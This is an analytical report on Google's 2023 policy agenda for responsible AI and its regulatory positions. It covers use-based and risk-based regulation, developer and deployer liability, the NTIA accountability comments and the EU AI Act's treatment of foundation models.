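# Google's 2023 Policy Agenda for Responsible AI Progress and its regulatory positions since

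## Background to the paper and who was behind it

Google's *A Policy Agenda for Responsible Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, published on 19 May 2023, is a white paper of about 15 pages that sets out the AI policies the company wanted governments to adopt. Its recommendations come under three headings, which Google calls pillars: opportunity (research funding, worker training and laws that make AI easier to build), responsibility (rules and standards to prevent harm) and security (keeping malicious users away from the technology). Most people know the paper by the shorter wording in the heading of the blog post that launched it, "A policy agenda for responsible AI progress: Opportunity, Responsibility, Security".

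The paper has no named author. Kent Walker, president of global affairs at Google and its parent company, Alphabet, presented it to the public. Walker (2023), in *A policy agenda for responsible AI progress*, introduced the three pillars under his own name and repeated some of the paper's sentences word for word. The white paper ends with a phrase from the columnist Thomas Friedman, "complex adaptive coalitions", and with a hope that ideas from "across the AI ecosystem" will help society through the transition. Both had already appeared in Google's *A shared agenda for responsible AI progress*, a post Walker wrote a few weeks earlier. The same team probably worked on both documents, though this doesn't prove that Walker drafted the white paper.

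### Kent Walker's job

Walker joined Google in 2006 and oversees its dealings with governments around the world, according to the company's biographical page, *Kent Walker*. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, an interview for the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, Duffy says Walker's duties include public policy, legal and regulatory affairs, compliance, content safety, philanthropy and "responsible innovation". The Washington Times describes him as the company's chief legal officer.

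Walker's department would argue over any AI bill and then carry out the duties it imposed on Google. That is probably why he, rather than a research scientist, speaks for the company on AI law. He also defends Google against other kinds of rules. The Washington Times cites a blog post in which he argued that legislation to check Big Tech could stifle innovation by making companies seek government approval before starting programs. Google's page on him lists a November 2024 post attacking a "staggering" proposal from the US Justice Department. His AI proposals may still be good, but they come from someone whose job is to protect the company.

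### What Google had said before 2023

Google's public position on AI rules began with rules for itself, the AI Principles, which it published in June 2018 after employee protests led it to drop a Pentagon contract for interpreting drone footage (ETCentric, *Google’s AI White Paper Calls for Self-Regulation, Not Laws*, 2019). Google's *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023) reprints the principles, which set out seven objectives and list four kinds of AI that the company said at the time it would not build, including weapons and surveillance tools that violate internationally accepted norms. The principles made no requests of governments. Under the first objective, "be socially beneficial", Google would go ahead where the likely benefits "substantially exceed the foreseeable risks and downsides", a test it later urged on regulators in various forms.

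In January 2019, Google published *Perspectives on Issues in AI Governance*, a white paper of about 30 pages. It covers five matters on which Google wanted guidance from governments: how well an AI system must explain its output, how to judge whether it is fair, what safety checks are enough, when a person must stay involved in a decision, and who is liable when something goes wrong. Among its more concrete ideas, Google suggested certification marks for systems that had passed safety tests, and caps on liability in fields where fear of lawsuits might hold back useful products.

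Google expected self-regulation and co-regulation (in which industry and government share the work of making and enforcing rules) to suffice "in the vast majority of instances", within the limits that existing agencies already set. *Engaging policy stakeholders on issues in AI governance*, the Google post that launched the paper, gave the example of medical devices, whose rules should continue to apply whether or not a device contains AI. Such rules are enforced by a sectoral regulator, an agency that oversees a single field, such as medicine, banking or aviation. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported the paper as a warning against excessive regulation. ETCentric's headline, which included the words "Not Laws", reflects the paper's emphasis but slightly overstates it, since Google did ask for minimum standards of explanation sector by sector.

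Walker was already speaking for Google on AI ethics in 2019, when he announced in a post an advisory council of eight outside experts to consider hard cases such as facial recognition. The trade site Telecoms.com covered the post in *Google weighs in with its own AI ethics ideas*. Google dissolved the council in April 2019, after employees protested over one of its members.

The tone changed in January 2020, when Google chief executive Sundar Pichai, who had just taken charge of Alphabet as well, wrote in the *Financial Times* that he had no doubt AI needed regulation. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quotes him as adding, "It is too important not to." For Pichai, the only question was how to regulate it. Drozdiak (2020), in *A.I. needs to be regulated*, reported for Bloomberg on his call for the United States and the European Union to coordinate their rules. The Philadelphia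 Inquirer (2020) was unimpressed, writing that Silicon Valley executives had begun embracing regulation "[a]s long as the rules are written on their terms."

Soon afterwards, Google's *Building a responsible regulatory framework for AI* (2020) asked regulators to review particular uses of AI, leave basic research alone, and rely on sectoral regulators before creating anything new. In comments to the US Office of Management and Budget, which was drafting instructions for federal agencies, Google also supported weighing costs against benefits and avoiding "unnecessary barriers". Google's longer *Recommendations for Regulating AI* followed, with twelve recommendations. It is undated, but it quotes Pichai's line from 2020 and was in circulation by mid-April 2023, when Weights & Biases' *Googles New AI Regulation Recommendations* summarised it. Weights & Biases, which sells tools to AI developers,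 liked most of the recommendations but cautioned that some might serve Google's business interests.

In the *Recommendations*, Google conceded that self-regulation "is not enough", a real change from 2019. It accepted that a company should carry out and document a risk assessment before any launch, and that independent auditors should periodically examine how companies manage AI risk. The audits would examine a company's processes rather than test whether its product was safe. The basic design, in which existing agencies apply existing law to particular uses, had hardly changed.

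### The five principles of the "shared agenda"

Walker condensed this material in *A shared agenda for responsible AI progress*. Its five principles for lawmakers closely follow the first five of the twelve recommendations. The post dates from the spring of 2023. It mentions the growing number of people using Google's chatbot Bard, whose opening Google (2023) announced on 21 March. In his launch post of 19 May, Walker dated the "shared agenda" to "a few weeks ago".

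1. "Build on existing regulation." Laws on privacy, safety and discrimination already apply to AI, so governments should use those before they write new ones.
2. "Adopt a proportionate, risk-based framework focused on applications." The strictness of a rule should depend on how much harm a given use of AI could do, and responsibility should differ between those who build a system and those who use it.
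3. "Promote an interoperable approach to AI standards and governance." Countries should align their rules, so that a company does not face a conflicting set in each market.
4. "Ensure parity in expectations between non-AI and AI systems." Regulators should compare an AI system with the person or process it would replace, since neither is perfect.
5. "Promote transparency that facilitates accountability." Companies should disclose what helps users and officials hold someone responsible, which is less than everything.

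The third principle relies on technical standards, which are agreed specifications, for example from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), that a company can follow to show that it meets a rule. Google likes them because experts can revise a standard faster than a legislature can amend a law. Walker softened the wording of the fifth principle, which was "Recognise that transparency is a means to an end" in the *Recommendations*. The *Recommendations* said that publishing source code, for example, would explain little about a system's decisions while helping people to abuse it.

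The phrase "focused on applications" matters most for Google's later proposals. The *Recommendations* compared AI to mathematics and biology, which no government regulates with a single set of rules; the law deals with what people do with them. The 2020 framework paper illustrates this most clearly. The same image-recognition technology can pick out a tumour or sort holiday photos, and facial recognition is far more dangerous in public surveillance than in unlocking a phone. A single rule covering every use of a technology would be too strict for some uses or too lax for others.

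By risk-based regulation, Google means rules whose strictness depends on how much harm a use of AI could do. The *Recommendations* describe grading a possible harm by its severity, from negligible to catastrophic, and its likelihood, from very unlikely to very likely. A very unlikely catastrophe and a minor harm that is almost sure to happen can both count as high-risk. Google also wants regulators to consider the benefits that society forgoes if nobody uses the AI system. Considering these benefits favours leniency, and because they are hard to measure, a company with a product to sell has plenty to argue about.

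Regulating by use also determines who is responsible for an AI system. The developer builds the system or model, and the deployer uses it in a product or service. Google's *Recommendations* assigned nearly all the duties to the deployer. The deployer would assess the risks, as the only party that knows the setting, and would be "solely responsible" for disclosure. Google compared a supplier of AI components to a brickmaker, who can't predict every building the bricks will be used in.

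For a firm that sells one part of a hospital's scanning system, that seems fair. It is much less convincing for a general-purpose model, also called a foundation model, which has many uses, such as running a chatbot. If a model invents facts or readily gives dangerous instructions, every product built on it may inherit the fault, and a small deployer may be unable to find or fix it. Google had a financial interest in how responsibility was divided. In March 2023, as CRN's *Thomas Kurian* describes, it introduced new AI services for business customers, including the PaLM API, a tool for building products on Google's own language models. Google supplied the models for those products, while it both developed and deployed Bard. Walker's "shared agenda" refers only to "differentiated accountability among developers, deployers and users", which is vaguer than the earlier text and leaves room for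 some duties on developers.

The parity principle is based on the observation that people forgive a human's mistake more easily than a machine's. Google argued in the *Recommendations* that if regulators give in to that tendency, they will block systems that are flawed but still better than current practice. The company allowed for exceptions in both directions. In a crisis with too few doctors, a system for sorting patients might be worth using even if it is less accurate than a doctor. Self-driving cars might have to be much safer than human drivers, since plenty of people can drive. A system that does better on average may still be unacceptable if it does markedly worse for some groups.

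This rule is sensible for narrow tasks, and it would probably save lives in medicine. But it needs something to compare the AI with. Under Google's wording, regulators would use comparable current processes "(if existing)", or else a human alternative. The comparison is obvious for a system that reads X-rays. It is less clear for chatbots, which had brought the subject to the front pages. Millions of people consult them about anything, so the benchmark could be a search engine, a librarian or a friend.

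### The spring of 2023

OpenAI, backed by Microsoft, had released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Google was hurrying to compete. Google opened Bard to the public on 21 March 2023. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published the open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" the next day, according to the Center for American Progress (2023), a Washington think tank. The letter called on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Its signers included Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak.

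The letter challenged Google's view of regulation as well as its product plans. The signers wanted to restrain the training of models, before there is any application for a sectoral regulator to examine. Google's response, in the white paper and again in Walker's launch post, does not name the letter. "Calls for a halt to technological advances" are "unlikely to be successful or effective", it says, and a country that heeded them would risk losing AI's benefits and falling behind others. If Google did have the letter in mind, it was answering a broader demand than the signers had made. They had proposed a six-month pause on the most powerful systems, and the white paper does not discuss whether that would have been workable or useful.

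On 4 May 2023 Vice President Kamala Harris met Pichai and the chief executives of Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic at the White House to discuss the risks of AI. On 16 May Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified before a US Senate subcommittee and suggested that the government license the most capable models. Google published its paper three days later.

The EU's institutions were still negotiating the AI Act, a binding law for the whole bloc, and did not reach political agreement until December 2023. The white paper mentions the Act in passing, in a list of initiatives around the world. Walker's launch post ends with a shorter list of efforts that Google found encouraging: Singapore's AI Verify, a testing framework; the British government's "pro-innovation approach"; and the risk management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The closing lines of a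 blog post should not be given too much weight, but this list omits the AI Act. The Singaporean and American frameworks on it were voluntary, and the British plan relied at first on existing regulators without a new law.

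## What the May 2023 paper asked governments to do

The white paper contains six pages of numbered recommendations, most of them a sentence or two long and given without supporting arguments. Google addresses them to governments in general and seldom names a specific law or agency. Some are concrete enough for an outsider to check whether a government carried them out, while others only ask officials to "consider" or "explore" something.

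### Opportunity

The paper's longest list of requests deals with growth. Google wants governments to spend more on fundamental AI research in national laboratories and universities, to set "grand challenges" with rewards for meeting them, and to fund safety research "in concert with leading AI labs", which would include Google's own. Academics and small firms would get shared computing power and data. Public agencies would open more of their datasets, either by anonymising them or by letting researchers use confidential records without releasing them. Google also asks for AI research inside agencies that handle public health, the environment and disasters, AI training for civil servants, and help for universities to turn publicly funded inventions into products.

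On jobs, Google asks governments for computer science in schools, scholarships, career certificates for people without degrees, quicker visas and citizenship for AI specialists and their spouses, and retraining for workers whom AI displaces. It also asks for broadband, affordable housing and benefits that workers keep when they change employers. Few readers would object to much of this, but Google gives no sums, so a government could say it had followed the advice whether it doubled its research budget or added a single scholarship.

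The legal requests affect Google's business more directly. On privacy, Google wants "proportional" laws that protect personal information. It also wants the law to settle how developers may train models on personal details that happen to appear on public web pages, a practice it calls "incidental use". Developers train chatbot models on huge collections of web pages, which contain facts and gossip about people who never agreed to this use. In the European Union a company needs a legal basis for processing personal data, and in 2023 it was unclear which basis, if any, covered training. Google doesn't say whether people could object or have their data removed.

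On copyright, the Policy Agenda calls for systems that allow "appropriate and fair use" of protected works while leaving publishers and creators "choice and control" over reproduction. These aims conflict, because fair use is the American doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Google's wording is compatible either with treating model training as fair use, which would give a newspaper no say in it, or with giving the newspaper control, which would let it refuse or charge.

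Google also wants governments to clarify who could be liable when someone misuses an AI system. It lists researchers, creators, implementers and end users as possibilities but doesn't say which of them should be liable. The request doesn't cover the more ordinary case of a system failing while someone is using it as intended.

### Joint safety research and antitrust law

Google asked for a competition safe harbor for collaboration on AI safety research, both between companies and with governments. Such a rule protects companies from antitrust claims as long as they stay within set limits. The legal worry is real because rivals who share findings about dangerous behaviour in unreleased models may also reveal their commercial plans, which can raise antitrust concerns.

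The United States still had no such safe harbor in late 2026. A bill to keep antitrust law from deterring legitimate joint work on AI security was only a proposal in August, when Schnabel and Crane (2026) wrote about it in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had at one point secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, polled antitrust experts and reported in *AI & Antitrust* (2026) that most opposed an exemption but would welcome guidance from the antitrust agencies. One expert said industries had long used safety as cover for anticompetitive standards.

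On 18 September 2026, four chatbot subscribers sued Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI, alleging an illegal agreement to slow AI development, according to the Associated Press article *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (2026). Much of their evidence is public. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to cooperate on slowing down, and rivals including Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, publicly agreed the same day. Huamani, the AP reporter on the story, adds that the plaintiffs object to rivals agreeing to slow down together, but not to a company slowing down by itself.

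The safe harbor Google proposed in 2023 would probably not have helped it in this suit, because the proposal covered joint research and the suit is about how fast companies develop their products. A pact to slow down is closer to the "halt to technological advances" that Google dismissed in the same white paper. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, has since doubted the sincerity of AI companies that ask for both safety rules and antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Ferguson was talking about exemptions for limits on development, which go further than what Google sought in 2023.

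### Rules for high-risk systems

On regulation, Google follows the first of Walker's five principles and starts from existing agencies and laws. It asks governments to direct sectoral regulators to update their oversight and publish detailed guidance on how existing laws apply to AI, such as how discrimination laws apply when a company uses AI to make a decision. The guidance would also cover how companies can demonstrate compliance through international standards such as the ISO 42001 series, which was still in preparation. Agencies would report regularly on the gaps in capacity that keep companies from complying or regulators from supervising them. These requests are among the easiest in the paper to check, because anyone can see whether an agency has issued its guidance or report.

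ISO 42001 is a management standard. It describes how an organisation should assign responsibility for AI, assess risks and keep records. It doesn't set a minimum level of accuracy or fairness for models, so a company could comply with it and still sell a poor product.

New duties would apply only to a high-risk AI system. Google defines this as a system "intended for use in applications that pose a material risk" of significant harm to people or property, or of "imperiling access to essential services". It doesn't say what counts as material, significant or essential. The definition brings four duties with it:

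- **Documentation.** Someone must describe the system's intended use, known inappropriate uses and known risks, and advise "independent deployers and users" on managing them.
- **Risk assessment.** "[I]ndependent internal or external experts" must carry it out.
- **Disclosure.** The results of "capacity and risk assessments" must come out, with protection for trade secrets and for technology under government control.
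- **Alignment with standards.** All of these practices must follow the relevant standards and industry best practice as they develop.

A deployment that broke the rules would bring "proportionate penalties", after a reasonable opportunity to cure the problem.

Because the second duty is "internal," a company could meet it with its own employees, provided they were independent in some sense that Google doesn't define. They might work in a separate department, or their pay might not depend on the launch. There is precedent for this in banks, which have long relied on internal auditors, but banks also have outside examiners. Google also doesn't say whether companies should disclose the results to the public, the regulator or only the customer. It justifies the opportunity to cure on the grounds that the technology is new, which seems fair for incomplete paperwork but much less so once a system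 has hurt somebody.

Google concedes that concentrating rules on the riskiest uses "can also deter innovation in the highest-value applications". Software that looks for cancer, for example, is both risky and valuable. Google adds that transparency can come at the expense of accuracy, security and privacy. The first admission is candid for a paper whose regulatory plan depends on singling out high-risk uses, but Google does little to address the problem. It would require agencies to consider efficiency and productivity alongside transparency, fairness, privacy, security and resilience, but it doesn't rank them, so a regulator could use the list to defend a strict rule or a lax one.

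### A loan-scoring tool

Google gives lending as one example of a field where AI could correct human prejudice or learn it from past decisions. Suppose a software company builds a loan-scoring tool on a general-purpose model rented from a large AI developer, and a bank uses the tool to decide who gets a loan. Google doesn't work through a case like this, and it puts the duties on "systems" without saying which company is responsible, so what follows is inference from its wording.

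The banking regulator would act first, by explaining how the law against discrimination in lending applies to AI credit scores and which standards a bank could use to show that it complied. The scoring tool would very likely count as high-risk, because a wrongful refusal can cause someone to lose a house and because credit may be an "essential service".

The software company would probably write the documentation, since Google wants it to include advice for independent deployers, in this case the bank. The documentation might say that the tool is for personal loans, that it should not be used for business loans, and that it is less reliable for people with short credit histories. This is a small shift from Google's earlier *Recommendations*, which had left nearly all such duties with the deployer.

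Experts from either company could then do the risk assessment. They might check whether the tool rejects applicants from one ethnic group more often than applicants from another with the same repayment record. They would need data on applicants' ethnicity, and Google acknowledges that fighting bias can require demographic data that raises privacy questions. The software company could disclose the error rates and keep the scoring method secret. If the tool went into use without any of this, the bank would probably face the penalty, because Google ties penalties to deployments. Applicants already harmed would have to rely on existing discrimination law.

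The developer of the underlying model seems to have no duties, because Google's definition depends on the application for which a system is intended, and a general-purpose model has no single intended application. If the model has learned from its training text to associate certain neighbourhoods with unpaid debts, the software company can test for the effect, but it can't inspect the training data or retrain the model. Only the developer can do those things, and it has no duty to check for the problem. A contract might require it to check, if the software company had the bargaining power to insist. A developer that advertised its model for lending might also fall under the definition, which would give developers a reason to be vague about what their models are for.

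One recommendation departs from Google's use-based definition. Under security, in the last group of requests before the conclusion, Google tells governments to "consider thresholds (e.g., size, capability)" beyond which AI systems may bring "novel risks that require additional oversight". Size and capability are properties of a model, however it is used. A threshold based on them would cover a general-purpose model before it had any application, which the use-based definition can't do.

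The threshold proposal departed from the rest of the paper and came three days after Altman suggested licences. But Google committed itself to very little. It did not propose a specific threshold, an overseer or any requirements for models above the threshold, and neither the paper's executive summary nor Walker's launch post mentions thresholds. The idea also would not obviously help the loan applicant, because bias in lending is an old risk and a small model can be as biased as a large one.

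### Trade controls and government use of AI

On security, Google first asks for "next-generation" trade controls, meaning government limits on selling or sending technology to certain countries, firms or uses. These would target specific applications of AI software that governments consider security risks, and specific entities that support AI research in ways that could threaten global security.

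When the paper came out, the United States had already restricted exports to China of the advanced chips that companies use to train large models. Those restrictions, imposed in October 2022, are easier to enforce than controls on software because few firms make such chips and customs officers can count them. But a country that can't get enough chips will struggle to train any large model, harmless or dangerous. Google's paper doesn't mention chips. Under its approach, a government might ban exports of a program that breaks into computer networks but allow exports of a translation program built with similar techniques. That would do less damage to ordinary trade, including Google's, but it would be harder to enforce because anyone with a copy of the software can send it abroad in minutes.

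A control on entities requires exporters to get permission before dealing with a laboratory or company that a government has put on a list. Google's phrase "provide support" could include suppliers of money, data, computing power or staff, and the paper doesn't narrow it down.

This policy is too vague for anyone to test whether a government has adopted it. Google asks for "optimal" controls but gives no example of a dangerous application and names no country of concern. Walker used softer language, saying governments should "explore" such controls; the word in the white paper is "develop". When The Washington Times (2023) asked Google about concerns over China, the company declined to answer and referred the newspaper to the white paper, which doesn't answer the question.

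The other security requests are less contentious. Google wants governments and companies to share information about weaknesses in AI systems, and like-minded countries to set up joint research centres. It also wants officials to look for ways to identify and block disinformation campaigns that use faked images or video, especially around elections. On alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, Google asks for joint research by industry, universities, governments and civil society, and for new institutions to support the work, but names no budget or body for this. Its request for "strategies" to align advanced AI with human values restates the problem.

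Google also wanted governments to buy more AI. It asked them to reform procurement so that more companies could compete for contracts, remove barriers to data sharing between agencies, and form small teams of people and machines that could find a ship lost at sea within hours or days. Google sells AI services and would be an obvious bidder. In its introduction to these requests, Google also wrote of AI improving "intelligence and military performance", five years after it gave up its Pentagon drone contract.

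### International coordination

Most of the requests on international policy aim to let a company build an AI product once and sell it in many countries. Google asks allied countries not to restrict data flows between them, so that developers have good data for their models. It wants common regulatory approaches and vocabulary, drawn from the work of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body whose members are mostly wealthy democracies. It also wants allied countries to pool computing power and data for academics and small firms, and to warn one another about economic espionage and attacks on AI systems.

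Google asks governments to use trade agreements to support "consistent and non-discriminatory" AI regulation and to avoid treating AI applications differently from place to place. Companies have good reason to want this, since conflicting rules are expensive and small exporters can least afford the lawyers. But this request would constrain governments more than the paper's others, because a trade agreement binds later legislatures. If a country later wanted stricter rules than its neighbours on facial recognition, for example, its trading partners might challenge the law as a trade barrier. Google doesn't discuss that possibility or say how much difference between countries' rules it would accept.

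Google proposed a Global Forum on AI to develop shared methods. The forum would standardise red-teaming (in which testers attack a system to find its faults), rewards for outsiders who report bugs or bias, and watermarks or other labels that help people recognise AI-generated media. Its model was the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, which Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and Google's YouTube founded in 2017. That forum helps platforms recognise terrorist material that another member has already found. The model suits technical work, where firms gain by sharing what they know. It is less useful as a guide to enforcement, and Google's proposal gives the new forum no power to compel companies.

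It is unclear who would have run it. The white paper describes it as a "multistakeholder partnership", a term that normally includes governments and civil society. In his launch post, Walker described "leading companies" coming together to form it. The Frontier Model Forum, which Google started with three other AI companies that July, matched Walker's description.

### First reactions

The paper at first attracted little detailed comment, mostly from the trade press. Search Engine Journal's *Google Policy Agenda Reveals AI Regulation Wishlist* took Google's position to be that less regulation is better. That is too strong, given the new duties for high-risk systems, and the same article calls several of the recommendations sensible. Its best observation is that Google mentions open-source AI, which other people can download and modify, only once, in the request to clarify liability for misuse.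 Many people at the time saw open-source AI as a serious competitor to Google's own models.

Search Engine Journal also asked whose interests the standards would serve, noting that someone who had been a Silicon Valley executive for twenty years chaired the committee responsible for ISO 42001. The question is fair, since Google wants companies to be able to prove compliance through those standards. The article makes the same complaint about the OECD, but less convincingly, because it confuses the organisation with its AI Policy Observatory, a single project with private partners.

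McKay, who edits the AI news site Maginative, was friendlier in *Google's Policy Agenda for Responsible AI Deserves Consideration and Critique* and found the overall case compelling. But McKay wanted oversight bodies to enforce clear rules for high-risk systems in place of self-regulation, and warned against an "arms race" mentality in the security pillar. McKay also thought that global alignment shouldn't crowd out rules suited to a particular region, which directly opposes what Google wanted from trade agreements. McKay suggested that Google post the paper on GitHub, where programmers edit one another's work, and let the public propose changes.

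The day before Google published its paper, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, noted a warning from Margaret Mitchell and Timnit Gebru that lawmakers should take care not to defer too much to industry when writing new AI laws. Mitchell and Gebru had once led Google's Ethical AI team together.

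## The rest of 2023: a preferred regulator, the AI Opportunity Agenda and the EU AI Act

In the white paper, Google told governments to work through their existing agencies but didn't name a coordinator. Google named one within a month. In April 2023 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, an office of the US Commerce Department, had asked the public how to hold AI developers to account, for example through audits and certification. It received more than 1,400 comments by the deadline of 12 June. Google's comment was 33 pages, longer than Microsoft's and OpenAI's combined, according to Torres in *Microsoft, Google, OpenAI Respond to Biden's Call for AI Accountability*.

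### One agency or many

Google asked for a hub-and-spoke model, with a central technical agency as the hub and sectoral regulators as the spokes. For the hub, it suggested the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose voluntary risk framework Walker had praised in May. NIST might, for example, develop a way to measure how often a model produces made-up facts, and a medical regulator could then decide what error rate to allow in software that drafts hospital notes.

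Google wanted to avoid the alternative, a "Department of AI". Newsio's *Google challenges OpenAI’s calls for government A.I. czar*, a repost of a CNBC report, quotes Google's objection to a new agency writing "upstream rules" that can't adapt to the many settings in which people use AI. Walker made the same case to The Washington Post, in remarks that appear in Competition Policy International's *Google and OpenAI disagree on government oversight of AI*. He argued that AI would affect so many sectors that regulators needed to understand the "unique nuances" of each.

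People with little else in common shared Google's preference for existing agencies over a new AI regulator. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, wanted AI systems certified before anyone deployed them, but thought the process should depend on the system's purpose and that existing agencies should assert their authority. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, sided with Google in *Google comes out against a 'Department of A.I.'* for nearly the opposite reason, because it feared "convoluted and costly" certification. Choosing existing agencies therefore doesn't determine how strict the rules will be.

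OpenAI and Microsoft wanted the government to license the most capable models. Microsoft agreed that existing law suited most applications, but it treated foundation models as a special case because so many products depend on them. According to Fortune's *Microsoft president says the U.S. must create an A.I. regulatory agency* (2023), the company wanted a new agency and licences for powerful models and for the data centres that train and run them. OpenAI's *Comment on NTIA AI Accountability Policy* (2023) suggests requiring a licence to create models "likely to prove more capable than models previously shown to be safe". A licence holder might have to assess risks before release and meet high security standards, as companies do in aviation and drug manufacturing. OpenAI limited the idea to "future generations" of models, so the ones it was already selling would probably not have needed a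 licence.

A licence can also keep competitors out. GeekWire's *How can humanity reap AI’s rewards and minimize its risks?* points out that Microsoft had nearly 350 employees working on the governance of new technologies, which a start-up could hardly match. Open-source developers might struggle most, a concern that Washington Examiner's *A ‘Department of AI’?* lists among the arguments against a single agency. But the main weakness of Google's plan, according to the same article, is that NIST can't enforce anything unless Congress gives it new powers.

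The Center for AI Policy's *Statement on Google's AI Principles* takes this objection further. The group, which lobbied for stricter AI safety rules, argued that 20 agencies would each struggle to hire people who could evaluate an advanced model, and that developers would face 20 sets of paperwork. It preferred a single expert regulator for general-purpose models, and said NIST didn't want to become a regulator. The gap in the loan-scoring example also remained under Google's plan, since no agency was clearly responsible for examining the underlying model before anyone built a product.

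The companies' positions were closer than the headlines suggested. OpenAI called sector-specific work a "critical part" of accountability, and Walker told The Washington Post that he was "not opposed" to a new regulator that would license large language models, though he wanted the government to look at AI "more holistically". A government could have done both, letting existing agencies handle products and licensing a few very capable models. Anthropic's proposal fell in between. According to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, And Anthropic Respond To NTIA’s Call For Accountability*, Anthropic wanted developers to report large training runs to regulators in confidence and to let outsiders attack their models before release.

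Google's best arguments were against an agency in charge of all AI, which would have had trouble writing one set of rules for hospitals and airlines. Those arguments are weaker against a licence limited to the most capable models. Google also asked that new rules not hinder Search, Gmail, Maps and Translate, all of which use AI. A broad AI department might have regulated those products, but OpenAI's proposed licence probably would not have covered them.

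On 26 July 2023, while governments considered these proposals, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic announced the Frontier Model Forum, a body for companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members of what may be* (Confino, 2023) called it a trade organisation that would help shape regulation. It took on some of the shared safety work that Google had imagined for its Global Forum on AI, but it had a narrower subject and only companies as members. It is unclear whether Google saw the new body as a first step towards the Global Forum or as a substitute.

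### The AI Opportunity Agenda

Google published its second policy paper of the year on 14 November 2023. In the preceding weeks, President Biden had signed an executive order on AI and the G7 had agreed a code of conduct for developers. Walker (2023), in *An opportunity agenda for AI*, welcomed both and said it was time to "widen the aperture", arguing that governments should look for "opportunities to seize" as well as harms to avoid.

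The argument for this is sound. Officials who approve a harmful product can expect an inquiry, while those who delay a useful one rarely hear from the people it would have helped. A regulator that counts only harms will therefore tend to be too cautious. But benefits are easy to exaggerate, as the examples in Google's *The AI Opportunity Agenda* show. The paper says one college raised its graduation rate from 54% to 86% by using AI to identify students at risk of dropping out and giving them extra support. The support may account for most of the improvement, and Google doesn't try to separate its effect from that of the AI.

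The most ambitious proposal was a Global Resource for AI Research, which governments would set up together to give academics and smaller companies computing power, data and software. It would also help poorer countries train their own researchers and developers. Google took the idea from a proposed US national resource and cited an institute in Sofia, Bulgaria, as a model. Google had helped launch the institute by paying for cloud infrastructure. The proposal addressed a real shortage, since few universities could afford to train a large model. But Google didn't estimate the cost or say who would run the resource and decide which researchers could use it.

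A global AI Corps would give workers hands-on practice with AI in their jobs. Google also wanted "AI adjustment assistance" to retrain people whose work AI disrupts, particularly low-paid workers and people in rural areas. It admitted that past programmes of this kind, such as US aid for workers who had lost their jobs to foreign trade, had been "insufficient". It also warned that if AI takes over routine tasks, beginners may lose the work they used to learn from. Google advised schools against narrow recommendations such as "learn to code", since AI might soon handle basic programming, whereas in May it had simply asked for computer science in schools.

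Google's four legal policies are more specific than their counterparts in the May paper:

1. **Shared decisions within government.** No single agency should settle a major AI question alone. A dispute over data, for example, may involve officials responsible for privacy, security, trade and economic growth. This would make it harder for a privacy regulator to stop a practice that an economics ministry liked.
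2. **Copyright exceptions for training.** The law should let developers train models on publicly available data. In May Google had asked for fair use while also promising publishers "choice and control". Now it called a permissive copyright law "one strong predictor" of national leadership in AI, without giving evidence. It wanted policymakers to hear from creators who use AI tools, but didn't mention creators whose work the models learn from.
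3. **Risk-based regulation.** Regulators should hold responsible whichever party has the most control over preventing a harm, whether developer, deployer or user. This is fairer than Google's older position, which left nearly everything to the deployer, and it could put substantial duties on the developer of a general-purpose model.
4. **Privacy and security by design.** Companies should build in protection for personal data and give people notice and control. Developers should still be able to process publicly available data, which largely answers in their favour the question about personal details on web pages that Google had raised in May.

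Under the heading "Enabling Regulation", Google added three tests for any AI rule, all taken from the principles Walker had published in the spring. A rule should be proportionate to the risk of the application, treat AI on a par with non-AI systems, and allow compliance through common technical standards. The tests' purpose had changed, because Google now wanted regulators to ask which rules would encourage people, especially small businesses, to adopt AI. That could mean clearer rules, which would help everyone, or weaker ones. An agency with a duty to promote a product may also find it harder to police it.

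The AI Opportunity Agenda, published in November, left out the May agenda's security pillar and its suggestion that governments consider extra oversight of AI above thresholds of size or capability. The May agenda had called for both open data flows among allies and controls on dangerous exports. The new trade section dropped the controls and focused on keeping data and AI services moving across borders. Weeks earlier, the United States had withdrawn its support for binding rules on data flows at the World Trade Organization, and Google called for a "renewed focus" on such rules there and in Pacific trade talks.

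Google explains that the new paper "builds on" the three-pillar agenda and concentrates on using AI for scientific and social progress. That is reasonable, and the omissions do not prove that Google had abandoned its security requests. The omission of thresholds is more noticeable because the subject was so current. Bareis (2023) noted in *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* that Biden's order required developers to notify the government of safety tests on foundation models. In Brussels, talks on similar duties had broken down four days before Google's paper appeared.

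### The fight over foundation models in Brussels

The European Commission's original proposal for the AI Act, in April 2021, was close to what Google had long recommended. It banned a few applications, imposed strict rules on those classed as high-risk, and left most others alone. It had few provisions for models with hundreds of possible uses. In late 2022 the Council, which represents the member states, wanted to apply some of the high-risk rules to general-purpose systems but left the details for later. In March 2023 two leading members of the European Parliament proposed treating systems like ChatGPT as high-risk outright.

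By June the Parliament had settled on milder rules. Foundation models would not automatically count as high-risk, but their developers would have to deal with foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Developers of models that generate text or images would also have to disclose that AI had made the output and publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training. The Parliament, Council and Commission then entered "trilogues", closed negotiations over the final text.

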